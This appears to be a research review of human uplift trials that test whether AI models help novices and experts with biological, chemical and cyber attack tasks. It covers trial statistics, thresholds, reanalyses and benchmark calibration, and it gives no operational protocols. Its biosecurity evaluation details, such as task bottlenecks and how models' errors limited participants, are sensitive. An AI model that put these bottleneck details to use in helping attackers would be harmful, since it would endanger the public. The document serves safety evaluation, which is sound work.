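A plan with 2.5 times as many points isn't 2.5 times as likely to work. If every plan contains a mistake that would stop the project, the chance of success could be close to zero in both groups. Developers could avoid some of these problems by setting limits on the AI group's score and on the number of plans without critical failures. They should also say how they will treat uncertainty. For example, a rule requiring stronger safeguards unless the whole confidence interval is below 2.8 would have given a clear answer for Opus 4.

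### From novices to experts

Anthropic's later trials have mostly tested people with more training. To test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's threshold for notable capability was an average below 1.8.

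Anthropic reports that the Mythos group did significantly better than the internet group, which had only six people. The comparison between models is less reliable because the trials had different time limits. People in an earlier trial with Opus 4.5, which is older than Opus 4.6, averaged 5.6 failures, but they had four days instead of three. The model working as an agent averaged 4.0 failures over five runs, so the biologists seem to have added little to what it could do alone.

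Some of the newer exercises have no internet-only comparison group. In one for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic formed five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled AI user, and gave them all the model. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but without a comparison group this is only their opinion. In a chemistry trial, seven chemists used the model and three used only the internet. Anthropic described the uplift as significant but gave no scores for either group.

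Another exercise compared specialists with generalists on a beneficial task, protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Six biologists each worked with an AI expert and Mythos 5. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had canceled out the specialists' advantage. But if all six teams had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better, although graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

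Researchers can use this design to study whether AI can replace rare expertise, but not to measure uplift. For that, they would also need to test specialists and generalists without AI and check whether the gap between the two groups was smaller with it.

The change of focus makes sense because Anthropic already applies safeguards designed to stop novices from making known weapons, and now has to decide whether a model would help experts develop new ones. According to the news outlet WDBO, the company said in September 2026 that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to help sophisticated users do this, but that it was no longer certain about current models.

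| Feature | GPT-4 (2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Mythos Preview (2026) | Mythos 5 team exercise (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50 PhD biologists, 50 students | Outside participants and Anthropic staff | Outside participants, 8–10 per group | PhD biologists: 12 with Mythos, 10 with Opus 4.6, 6 with internet only | Five mixed teams of three |
| Model settings | No refusals for experts, standard for students, no browsing | No safeguards | No safeguards, research tools | No safeguards, search and research tools | No safeguards, search and research tools |
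| Comparison | Internet | Internet | Internet | Internet and older model | None described |
| Time allowed | 5 hours | 12 hours over two days | Up to two days | 16 hours over three days | Not stated |
| Grading | Two outside experts and an AI grader | Deloitte | Deloitte | Rubric with 18 critical failures | Outside experts |
| Result | Accuracy up 0.88 points (experts) and 0.25 (students) | 24% to 50%, and 27% to 57% | 25% to 63% | 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6 | No plan without critical gaps |
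| Threshold | No agreed danger level; 8 out of 10 marked concern | Ratio of 2.8 acceptable, 5 significant risk | Same ratios | Under 1.8 critical failures | Ability to replace scarce specialists |
| Not disclosed | Full tasks and rubric | Group sizes, how people were assigned | Exact group sizes, how people were assigned | Who graded, how people were assigned | Scores, time allowed |

Few other developers have published comparable trials. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers and listed a human uplift trial for Anthropic but none for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. The list evidently leaves out older work, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 study. Amazon's much larger trial came later, and Reflection AI's had no internet group.

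### Trials that take longer than a release

METR notes that developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while the hands-on part of the 2025 laboratory trial alone took eight weeks. Even for written trials, Anthropic has had to use unfinished models. It ran a trial with an earlier version of Mythos Preview, then relied largely on automated tests to argue that the final version was no more dangerous. This shortcut is reasonable, but it brings back the dependence on automated tests that human trials were meant to reduce.

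Cost is a smaller obstacle to running a trial than it first appears. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, less than LAB-Bench, although METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, a leading benchmark, cost only $0.4 million. Developers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, whereas a trial needs new participants each time. But if models beat the experts within months, developers soon can't use the benchmark to rule out danger and have to pay for another one.

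Written trials can be much cheaper to staff. Walsh reports that OpenAI paid its experts $100 an hour, so paying all 50 for five hours would have cost $25,000. OpenAI also had to pay for software and security, and it found most of its expenses hard to avoid.

METR proposes running a trial every six months. Each would test several models, and developers would use benchmarks to check individual releases in between. AI companies could fund the trials jointly, or government institutes could run them. At the 2025 price, two trials a year would cost $3.8 million, or $760,000 per company if five companies split the cost equally.

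The weakness of this plan is the delay before results. Suppose each trial takes two months to run and two more to analyze. If a model were released the day after one trial began, the next would start almost six months later, and its results would arrive about ten months after release. METR accepts such delays only if the developer can tighten safeguards later and the risk in the meantime is tolerable, so models with published weights need testing before release. Developers also need safeguards ready before a trial shows they are necessary, since building them can take months.

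### When the developer judges its own model

A developer that tests its own model chooses the participants, the tasks and the level at which a result becomes worrying. It has a financial reason to find little danger, because safeguards cost money and may frustrate legitimate users. It could also gain from exaggerating the danger, since a dangerous model sounds powerful. The published trials don't show a consistent bias. OpenAI's statistical correction made GPT-4 look safer, though Marcus thought the correction was probably a mistake rather than deliberate. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards even though the result was below its own limit.

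Anthropic's changing threshold for expert help is a better example of the problem. In April 2026, it said that its rule, which applied to models that could "significantly help" people make new kinds of weapon, would already cover many models if read literally. By June, the test was whether a model could replace scarce human experts. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not, but admitted that the judgment was much less clear than before. The new wording is more precise, and Anthropic added safeguards anyway. Even so, a company shouldn't be the only one to decide whether its model has crossed a threshold that the company has just changed.

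Paying outsiders to do the work solves only part of this. Deloitte graded plans for Anthropic, but Anthropic hired Deloitte and drew the conclusions. Walsh observed that independent funding creates a different problem, because a university or nonprofit may be unable to get an unreleased model or one without safeguards.

A pooled fund could help if companies supplied money and model access while an independent body chose the researchers and set the threshold. The 2025 laboratory trial partly matched this arrangement, since Anthropic co-sponsored it through the Frontier Model Forum but Active Site ran it.

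For trials that stay inside a company, an outside reviewer should see the unpublished data and publish a judgment. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5 1* recommends this, noting that Anthropic had disclosed no such check of its biological and chemical findings for that model, although it had given outsiders access to assess other risks. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the public evidence, but they were concerned that it rested on so few experts, possibly fewer than ten, with only three for chemical weapons.

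## Reading null and small results

A nonsignificant result doesn't show that an effect is small. The 2025 laboratory trial had only about a 23% chance of detecting a doubling of novices' odds of success, so a null result was likely whether AI doubled those odds or did nothing. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely before the trial should lower their probability of a doubling from 50% to about 45% if all they learn is that the result wasn't significant.

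To show that an effect is small, researchers need a different test, and they have to decide first what counts as small.

### A margin fixed in advance

Drug researchers have tests for whether a difference is small enough to accept. If a new drug is cheaper or easier to take than an old one, its maker may only need to show that it isn't much worse. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers set a margin, the largest loss of benefit they would accept, and check whether the data rule out a loss that large. In an equivalence trial, they set a margin in both directions.

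The European drug regulator, EMA, expects the whole 95% confidence interval to fall on the acceptable side of the margin. It wants clinical as well as statistical reasons for the margin, but gives no general rule for choosing it. *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft open for comment until May 2026, is meant to replace EMA's current guidance.

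In an uplift study, the margin is the smallest uplift that would change a decision. A developer mainly needs to rule out a large benefit to attackers, so the one-sided non-inferiority test fits better than the equivalence test. Imagine that a developer decides before its trial that an increase of 10 percentage points would require stronger safeguards. These invented results would then lead to different conclusions:

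| People per group | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift in points (95% interval) | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 5% | 6% | 1 (−2 to 4) | Reassuring |
| 200 | 5% | 24% | 19 (12 to 26) | Alarming |
| 40 | 5% | 10% | 5 (−8 to 19) | Uninformative |

The result would be "no significant difference" in both the trial with 600 people per group and the trial with 40, but only the larger trial rules out a 10-point increase. A statistically significant increase can also be small enough to be reassuring. With 1,000 people per group, a rise from 5% to 8% is significant, but its confidence interval of about 1 to 5 points is well below the margin.

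The sample a trial needs depends on how large an increase it aims to rule out. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI and AI adds nothing, a trial needs about 97 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-percentage-point increase. It needs about 220 per group to rule out a doubling.

A badly run trial can pass this kind of test, because contamination, dropout and tasks that are too hard all push the measured uplift toward zero. If nobody in two groups of 77 succeeded, the interval would be about −5 to +5 points, which is inside the 10-point margin, but the researchers would have learned only that the task was too hard. Drug regulators call a trial's ability to reveal a real difference its assay sensitivity, and RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, lists it among the topics of the new draft. Uplift researchers could check assay sensitivity by adding a small group with a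 human tutor. If the tutored novices did no better than the internet group, a null result for AI would offer little reassurance.

### What the laboratory trial rules out

Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect a benefit, not to rule one out, and they set no margin of concern. Any margin applied to it now comes after the results. Their intervals still show which effects remain plausible:

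| Outcome | Uplift in points (95% interval) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Pipetting | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing human cells | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing the particle | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
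| Measuring RNA | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Whether the main result is reassuring depends on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Its upper limit of 6.9 points is below the invented 10-point margin, but the ratio could still be as high as 2.62. Ten points is a generous margin for this task because so few people succeeded without AI that a 10-point increase would have multiplied their success rate by two and a half. For growing cells, the interval allows a gain of 28 points. It excludes a doubling, but that means little because more than half the internet group succeeded, so their success rate could not have doubled.

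The main result rules out the 21.6-point gain that the team had planned to detect. It also rules out a fivefold increase, and the 15-point gain that METR gives as an example of what a future trial might find. It can't rule out that AI doubled the success rate or greatly reduced it.

### The estimate that came later

Hong and colleagues added the pooled model after seeing how few people had succeeded. It estimated a risk ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35) and 1.42 for a "typical" task (0.74 to 2.62). Each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model's assumptions hold. Under the model, the probability that AI improves success is 78% for the core sequence and 86% for a typical task.

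The measured ratio for the core sequence was below 1 while the modeled ratio was above 1, probably because the model builds the sequence from its separate tasks. The measured ratios for the three core tasks multiply to about 1.6, so such a model will tend to produce a ratio above 1, in favor of AI.

The team compared four models by how well each predicted held-out results. Allowing for differences in participants' skill improved the predictions a lot (the score rose from about −363 to −309, where higher is better). Pooling information across tasks hardly helped, raising the score only from −310.8 to −309.0. The trial therefore gives little evidence for or against the assumption that AI's effects on different tasks are related. The estimate for a typical task also depends on five quite different tasks being a fair sample of laboratory work.

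The main and "typical task" intervals happen to have the same upper limit, 2.62. Active Site's best estimate of uplift is between 0.69 and 2.4 times, which matches the model's interval for the core sequence, and it concludes that AI probably had no large effect. The plain interval also excludes very large ratios, so that conclusion doesn't depend on the model, though the claim that AI probably helped a little on the core sequence does.

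### How far the forecasters missed

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the main result before they knew it. These were their median forecasts:

| Forecasters | Success with internet only | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

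The median forecast for the AI group's success rate was about 22 percentage points too high. Superforecasters missed by 11 points and virologists by 35. Chance in the trial can't explain these errors, since the 95% interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about 2% to 13%. Virologists most underestimated how hard the tasks would be for novices, but their median forecasts for the trial's two groups imply a ratio of only 1.33, close to the later pooled estimate. None of the differences between groups of forecasters was statistically significant, so the survey is only weak evidence that superforecasters predict such trials better than scientists do.

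Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and re-estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial ruled out very large effects on one group of novices but did not rule out a doubling, so a modest change seems right.

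### What participants used at the bench

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of the DNA assembly task. Before starting the hands-on work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and a suitable way to join them. They could do both on a computer.

By the trial's original coding, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials and 56 of them requested the correct ones. Only 12 went on to assemble the DNA, a success rate of 21%, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. But the coding counted a request as correct if the right pieces were among those requested, and many people had asked for several. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks to see what each person used in their final attempt:

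1. Twenty-seven of the 60 used the wrong combination of pieces.
2. Four more used the right pieces but the wrong method.
3. That left 29 people with a workable choice, of whom 12 succeeded, or 41%.

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 ended with a choice that could not have worked, and the other 17 failed despite a workable one.

The 41% probably overestimates how well everyone would have done with good advice. The 29 participants who chose correctly may have been more careful or better at biology than the others. Using the final attempt adds another bias, because someone who chose correctly, made a mistake at the bench and then switched to the wrong pieces would count as having chosen badly. Rodriguez and colleagues call 41% an upper figure and acknowledge that the other participants might have failed at the bench even with the right pieces.

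By a rough estimate, if the 31 people with unworkable choices had received correct advice and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 would have assembled the DNA, or 32% instead of 16%. If those 31 had succeeded at half the 41% rate, the overall figure would have been 24%.

Rodriguez and colleagues also compared mid-2025 models with models from 2026. The older models made several consequential errors that the newer ones don't, such as recommending the wrong pieces or an unsuitable method. The older models were also much less reliable when the prompt was poor. Better handling of poor prompts may matter more for novices than a higher benchmark score, because experts usually write benchmark questions in precise technical language, while a beginner may leave out detail the model needs. But the comparison tested only the models' answers, with no new participants, so it can't show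 how many more novices would succeed.

### Tacit knowledge or bad advice

There is evidence for both explanations of the trial's null result, bad advice and hands-on difficulty. Bad advice better explains many of the DNA assembly failures, since most people who requested materials and failed ended with an unworkable plan. However, Rodriguez and colleagues chose this step partly because they expected AI to be useful for it, so it may not represent the other tasks. Hands-on difficulty clearly mattered too, since 17 people failed with a workable plan, and only 14 of the 53 AI users who had grown cells went on to produce the particle, even though staff supplied the DNA.

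"Tacit knowledge" also covers skills of very different difficulty. Jia and colleagues estimate that a beginner can learn simple manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. Their article and the reanalysis share an author, Nelly Mak, so they shouldn't count as two independent opinions.

The recoded figures for the AI group help explain why its members failed, but not why they did no better than the internet group, whose members may have made the same wrong choices without a chatbot. Researchers would need to check the internet group's notebooks in the same way to find out. A new trial could test more directly whether bad advice was the main obstacle by giving a random half of participants a correct list of pieces and a suitable method. If it was, that half should do much better.

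### When a small effect matters

Even convincing evidence that uplift is small may not settle a safety decision. If 100,000 people a year attempt online fraud and AI raises their success rate from 2% to 2.5%, 500 more frauds succeed each year. A trial would need about 14,000 people per group to detect that increase.

Even a small increase in probability matters when the harm is extreme. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median rose to 1.5% if AI gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The extra 1.2 percentage points amount to 1,200 expected deaths a year. These figures are judgments about hypothetical models, and the laboratory trial has since shown that strong scores on such tests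 don't guarantee that a model will help people with laboratory work.

A large ratio can matter little when the baseline chance of success is very low. If AI raises that chance from one in a million to one in 100,000, the ratio is 10, but 100 attempts would still produce only 0.001 expected successes. The increase is negligible for burglaries, but if each success would kill a million people, it adds about 900 expected deaths over those 100 attempts.

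The margin should therefore depend on how many people might try and how much harm each success would do. The resulting margin can be too small for any trial to test. If a government expects 20 attempts a year and wants AI to add no more than one success per century, the margin is 0.01 successes a year divided by 20 attempts, or 0.05 percentage points. With a starting rate of 1%, ruling out an increase that small would take more than 600,000 people per group. For the rarest and worst attacks, researchers can test a margin only on an easier proxy task, and must separately justify what the result implies about the attack itself.

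### How soon a null result expires

A finding that AI gives significant uplift usually stays relevant because later models tend to be at least as capable, although better safeguards could reduce the help people get. A null result goes out of date sooner. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. By April, according to SecureBio, an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was beating every expert score on SecureBio's fixed-question biology tests. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risk.

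The forecasters expected slow change. After learning the 2025 result, they predicted that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. The reanalysis, which came after those predictions, gives some reason to expect faster progress. Ten people in the AI group produced the particle but failed to assemble the DNA. If bad advice stopped all ten, and 41% of them would have succeeded with good advice, about eight of the 77 in total, or 10%, would have completed the core tasks. That is close to the forecast for 2030, though some of the ten probably failed for other reasons.

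The internet group's result should last longer because it doesn't depend on a particular model. METR values the trial partly for this baseline, which had been a major point of disagreement.

Developers could record why participants failed and ask each new model the same questions, to avoid relying on an outdated null result. Once a model no longer makes the errors that held participants back, the old result is no longer evidence that the model is safe, and the developer needs a new trial or stronger safeguards.

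## Combining stage results and checking automated tests against trials

Most trials test only part of a route to serious harm, but governments and developers need to know what AI adds to the whole route. Researchers can combine results from separate stages into one estimate, but that estimate depends on how they assume the stages fit together.

### Multiplying the stages

The simplest way to combine stage results is to multiply the success rates. If an attacker must complete five stages and has a 50% chance at each, the overall chance is 0.5⁵, or about 3.1%. If AI raises each chance to 60%, the overall chance is 0.6⁵, or about 7.8%, which is 2.5 times as high. A trial with 100 people per group would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the improvement at any one stage, so the combined effect can be substantial even when several stages show null results.

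Errors in the stage estimates also compound. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes Monte Carlo simulation, a standard way to handle this. A computer picks a value for each stage from its plausible range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the result varies. If each of five stages has an estimated 60% chance of success, with a 95% interval of 50% to 70%, and the errors are unrelated, the overall chance has an interval of roughly 5% to 11%. If all the errors are in the same direction, perhaps because participants were more able than real attackers, the overall chance could be from 3% to 17%.

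Multiplying the success rates for each stage gives the correct overall rate only if the list of stages is complete, every stage is necessary, and people who pass one stage are no more likely than anyone else to pass the next. The last condition rarely holds, because someone who is careful at one stage tends to be careful at the others.

### What correlation does to the estimate

Hong and colleagues allowed for this when they planned the 2025 laboratory trial. They expected these success rates:

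| Task | Internet group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Growing human cells | 53% | 58% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% |
| Producing the particle | 42% | 63% |
| All three, by multiplication | 13.0% | 31.2% |
| All three, with the planners' correlation | 18.8% | 40.4% |

They assumed a correlation of 0.40 between success at growing cells and success at producing the particle. For two tasks with success rates p and q and correlation r:

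chance of passing both = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

In the internet group, this gives 0.223 + 0.099, or about 32%, compared with 22% if the two tasks were unrelated. Multiplying by the 58.5% for DNA assembly gives 18.8%. For the AI group, the same formula gives 39.4%, but the published figure is 40.4%. Using 60% instead of 58% for growing cells would give the published total, so the 58% may be a misprint.

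Correlation widened the expected gap between the groups from 18.2 to 21.6 percentage points but lowered the ratio of their success rates from 2.4 to 2.1. In the five-stage example, if the same people passed every stage, AI would raise overall success from 50% to 60%. The gap would be 10 points and the ratio 1.2, compared with 4.7 points and 2.5 if the stages were independent. Ignoring positive correlation therefore tends to overstate the ratio and understate the number of extra successes.

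In the trial, multiplying the observed success rates for the three tasks underestimates how many people completed all three. It gives 1.2% for the internet group and 2.0% for the AI group, but the actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. Part of the error comes from counting cell growing twice, since only people who had grown cells could try to produce the particle. Counting it once gives 2.2% and 2.8%. The rest comes from the same people doing well at different tasks. In the internet group, five of the nine people who produced the particle also assembled the DNA, compared with nine of the other 67. The planners' assumption that DNA assembly was unrelated to the other two tasks now looks wrong, although the numbers are small.

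Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring success at each stage among people who passed the earlier ones. For the internet group, 42/76 × 9/42 × 5/9 equals the observed 5/76. This method requires the same people to attempt every stage. If different studies test different stages, researchers have to assume a correlation between success at one stage and success at another, and they should show how the result changes with other assumed correlations.

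### Why a gain at one stage may add nothing

Correlation between success at different stages can completely cancel the overall benefit of a gain at one stage. Suppose 50 of 100 people can pass the first stage of a two-stage task, and 20 of those 50 can also pass the second. AI helps another 20 people pass the first stage, but none of them can pass the second. Overall success stays at 20%, even though first-stage success rises by 20 percentage points.

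Bottlenecks are the stages that most limit overall success. If four stages each have a 90% success rate and a fifth has 2%, the overall chance is 1.3%. Raising the four easy stages to 100% increases it only to 2%, while raising the hard one to 10% increases it to 6.6%. Researchers can also define bottlenecks by cost. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe an analysis of cyberattacks that counted any step needing at least 10% of the attacker's resources as a bottleneck. They prefer to define bottlenecks by probability, which they think applies to more kinds of risk.

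Leaving a stage out of the calculation means assuming that everyone passes it. Suppose AI doubles success on the tested stages from 10% to 20%, and attackers have a 5% chance of passing the untested ones. If AI doesn't affect the untested stages, and success on them is independent of success on the tested ones, overall success rises from 0.5% to 1%. The ratio is still 2, but the increase is 0.5 percentage points instead of 10. If AI also doubles success on the untested stages, the ratio is 4. The laboratory trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, so its results can't show which case is more accurate.

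Retries usually shrink uplift. If AI raises the chance of success per attempt from 20% to 30%, ten independent attempts raise the overall chance from 89% to 97%, so AI adds little for an attacker who can keep trying. But attempts aren't independent when someone repeats the same mistake, and some stages allow only one attempt. A stage's success rate should therefore come from a study that allows about as many attempts as the attacker would have.

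Attackers may also have a choice of routes. If one route already offers a 50% chance of success and the attacker can try only one, raising another route's chance from 10% to 40% adds nothing, so testing only the second route would overstate uplift. Testing a single route can also understate uplift if it shows none there and misses a different route that AI has made much easier.

Finally, poor work at one stage can cause failure at the next. Suppose AI raises success at the first stage from 50% to 70% of people, but the additional 20% produce barely acceptable material. If the second stage works 60% of the time with good material and 20% of the time with poor material, overall success rises from 30% to 34%. Multiplying 70% by 60% would overstate this as 42%. The laboratory trial couldn't detect such a failure between DNA assembly and particle production, because staff supplied the DNA for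 the particle.

### Calibrating a benchmark against trials

Developers could rely more on benchmarks between trials if they knew what uplift to expect from a given score. Finding out would take four steps:

1. **Test the same tasks and models both ways.** Researchers score each model alone on the tasks, then measure how much it helps people compared with the internet.
2. **Fit a relation.** Each model supplies one point, with its score on one axis and its measured uplift on the other.
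3. **Predict a new model's result.** They publish the prediction before running the trial, so they can't adjust the relation to fit.
4. **State the range of validity.** They list the participants, tasks, tools and scores for which the relation has worked.

Suppose four models score 30, 45, 60 and 75 on an automated test, and trials find uplifts of 2, 5, 8 and 11 percentage points. Uplift then rises by 0.2 percentage points for each point of score, so a model that scores 70 should give an uplift of 10 points. But if each trial had 100 people per group and 5% succeeded without AI, the 95% interval for the slope would run from just below zero to about 0.4, so four trials with 800 people in total would not rule out that the score is unrelated to uplift.

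Extending the line to a model that scores 90 would be even riskier, because uplift could jump once a model stops making the one mistake that held users back. Kelly and colleagues recommend treating a single study's findings as evidence about one configuration of users, tasks and AI, not about AI in general. They also recommend that researchers say what further evidence would justify extending a claim. Claims based on a calibrated benchmark should be limited in the same way.

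### How little paired data exists

The study by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to the first step, because it scored both models and novices on the same tests. The relation between their scores differed from test to test. On the molecular biology test, novices with AI scored about half as high as models alone. The same proportion would predict a novice score of 0.21 on the human pathogen test, but novices matched the models' average of 0.41. The same ten people answered both tests, so differences between participants can't explain the mismatch.

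These results also come from different tests rather than different models. Participants could choose among several models, and few used the one that became available partway through, so the study can't show how uplift changes as models improve. The laboratory trial also pooled its models, so it provides at most one data point for each task. Anthropic's 2025 trial gave Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 to separate groups, but each group had only 8 to 10 people, so the two data points are very imprecise.

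The laboratory trial's only data point on DNA assembly is discouraging. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their high scores on a benchmark about this kind of work, but DNA assembly was the only individual task at which the AI group succeeded less often than the internet group.

### Why a fitted relation may fail

Hong and colleagues point out that experts write most biology benchmarks in technical language. Researchers could make the benchmarks more relevant to novices by scoring models on questions novices asked during a trial, in their own words.

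Users' skill may also improve over the years. A relation fitted to trials from several years would then mix the effect of better models with the effect of more practiced users. Including the same old model in every trial would help separate the two effects.

Benchmark scores can overstate or understate uplift in hands-on work. A higher-scoring model may provide no additional uplift if participants fail because they contaminate their cells. But a benchmark that tests only knowledge will miss the benefit of a model that can watch someone work and correct their technique.

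When models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, it is saturated and no longer distinguishes between them. Two models could both score 98% and still give a confused beginner very different help. METR also observes that scores on many benchmarks are highly correlated across fields. If all the scores rise together, a few trials can't show which benchmark measures the ability that matters, and the wrong benchmark may stop predicting trial results when a developer improves a model in only one area.

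### Expert judgment in place of trial data

The most detailed attempts to connect benchmark scores to risk use experts' estimates instead of trial results. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, divides an attack into steps and estimates each step's chance of success without AI. Experts then judge how that chance would change if attackers had a model with a given benchmark score, and a Monte Carlo simulation combines their answers. An earlier paper, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), describes a workshop held to demonstrate this for the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench and proposes using the results as indicative estimates for future models.

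*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, it estimated the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. It estimated that the AI systems of the time had increased the total risk in seven of the nine.

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the risk for one kind of attack, in two rounds with a discussion in between. They disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable AI. Language models simulating experts supplied the estimates for the other attacks, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. On the attack that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were similar to the human experts', but the simulated experts predicted a smaller total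 risk and expressed less uncertainty. Their lower uncertainty is a reason for caution, because agreement among simulated experts may reflect shared training more than knowledge.

Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Nobody has checked the estimated links between scores and success against the results of people attempting the same steps. The experts who forecast the laboratory trial overestimated the AI group's success by a wide margin, so such links could be badly wrong.

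Trial results could gradually replace the experts' guesses. Suppose experts expect 40% of an AI group to succeed, and researchers give that estimate the same weight as a trial of 20 people, 8 of whom succeeded. If 4 of 77 participants then succeed in the real trial, the updated estimate is 12 out of 97, or about 12%. This is a simple case of Bayesian updating, and the main difficulty is deciding how much weight to give the experts' estimate.

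### Amazon's threshold exceedance framework

Companies' safety policies often refer to "expert-level" or "material" help without saying how to measure it. For their 2026 Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues turned such phrases into a set of threshold exceedance criteria. Some specify who may take part and which weapons and stages a study must cover. Four others concern the model, and it has to exceed all of them before the framework counts it as providing uplift:

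- **Material uplift.** AI must improve at least one measure by enough to pass the study's statistical and practical tests.
- **Expert-level instruction.** Experts must rate at least 10% of AI-assisted plans as expert level or better.
- **Scientific instruction.** Software must find both instructional and scientific keywords in the model's conversations for more than 70% of AI-assisted plans.
- **Reliability.** Experts' average estimates of a plan's chance of success must exceed thresholds based on past plots and thefts.

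| Domain | Material uplift | Plans rated expert level | Estimated chance of delivery | Historical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

The framework has an explicit decision rule. A gain on one measure at one stage can count as material uplift, but experts also rate the whole plan because the stages have to fit together. However, the reliability criterion has two weaknesses. It covers only AI-assisted plans, so a high rating could reflect an easy task instead of help from AI. Its thresholds are also lowest for the types of attack where past attackers failed most often. A plan with a 10% chance of delivery would pass the radiological threshold, while one with a 50% chance would fail the chemical threshold. The radiological threshold is based on only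 3 successes in 42 plots, so the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

The framework's results are evidence about whether a benchmark could be calibrated against trials, though the framework doesn't attempt this itself. Scores on the keyword test, its only automated criterion, were between 96% and 98% in every domain, so the test couldn't distinguish the one domain with material uplift. Experts' ratings of instruction couldn't distinguish it either, because the chemical and radiological plans received almost the same share of expert-level ratings. This evidence is limited, since it covers only one model and four domains, but it suggests that impressive output is a poor guide to how much people gain from using a model.

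### What would justify replacing a trial

A benchmark needs less support if developers use it only to trigger precautions, because a false alarm usually does less harm than a false reassurance. Before a low score could replace a trial, researchers would need to show that:

- the relation holds for several models, from weak to strong, on the same tasks with similar participants
- predictions published in advance fall within a margin that is small enough for the safety decision
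- the relation holds for hands-on work and for both untrained and practiced users, if the threat model includes them
- the benchmark still separates the newest models, and no change in tools or training has made a low score misleading

Trials of models that the benchmark had cleared would matter most, because only those can reveal false reassurance. If trials confirmed the benchmark result for ten such models in a row, the benchmark's true rate of false reassurance could still be as high as 26% (the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit). At the two trials a year that METR proposes, testing ten cleared models, one per trial, would take five years. Testing several models in each trial would be faster, but an unusually strong or weak internet group would then distort the results for all of them.
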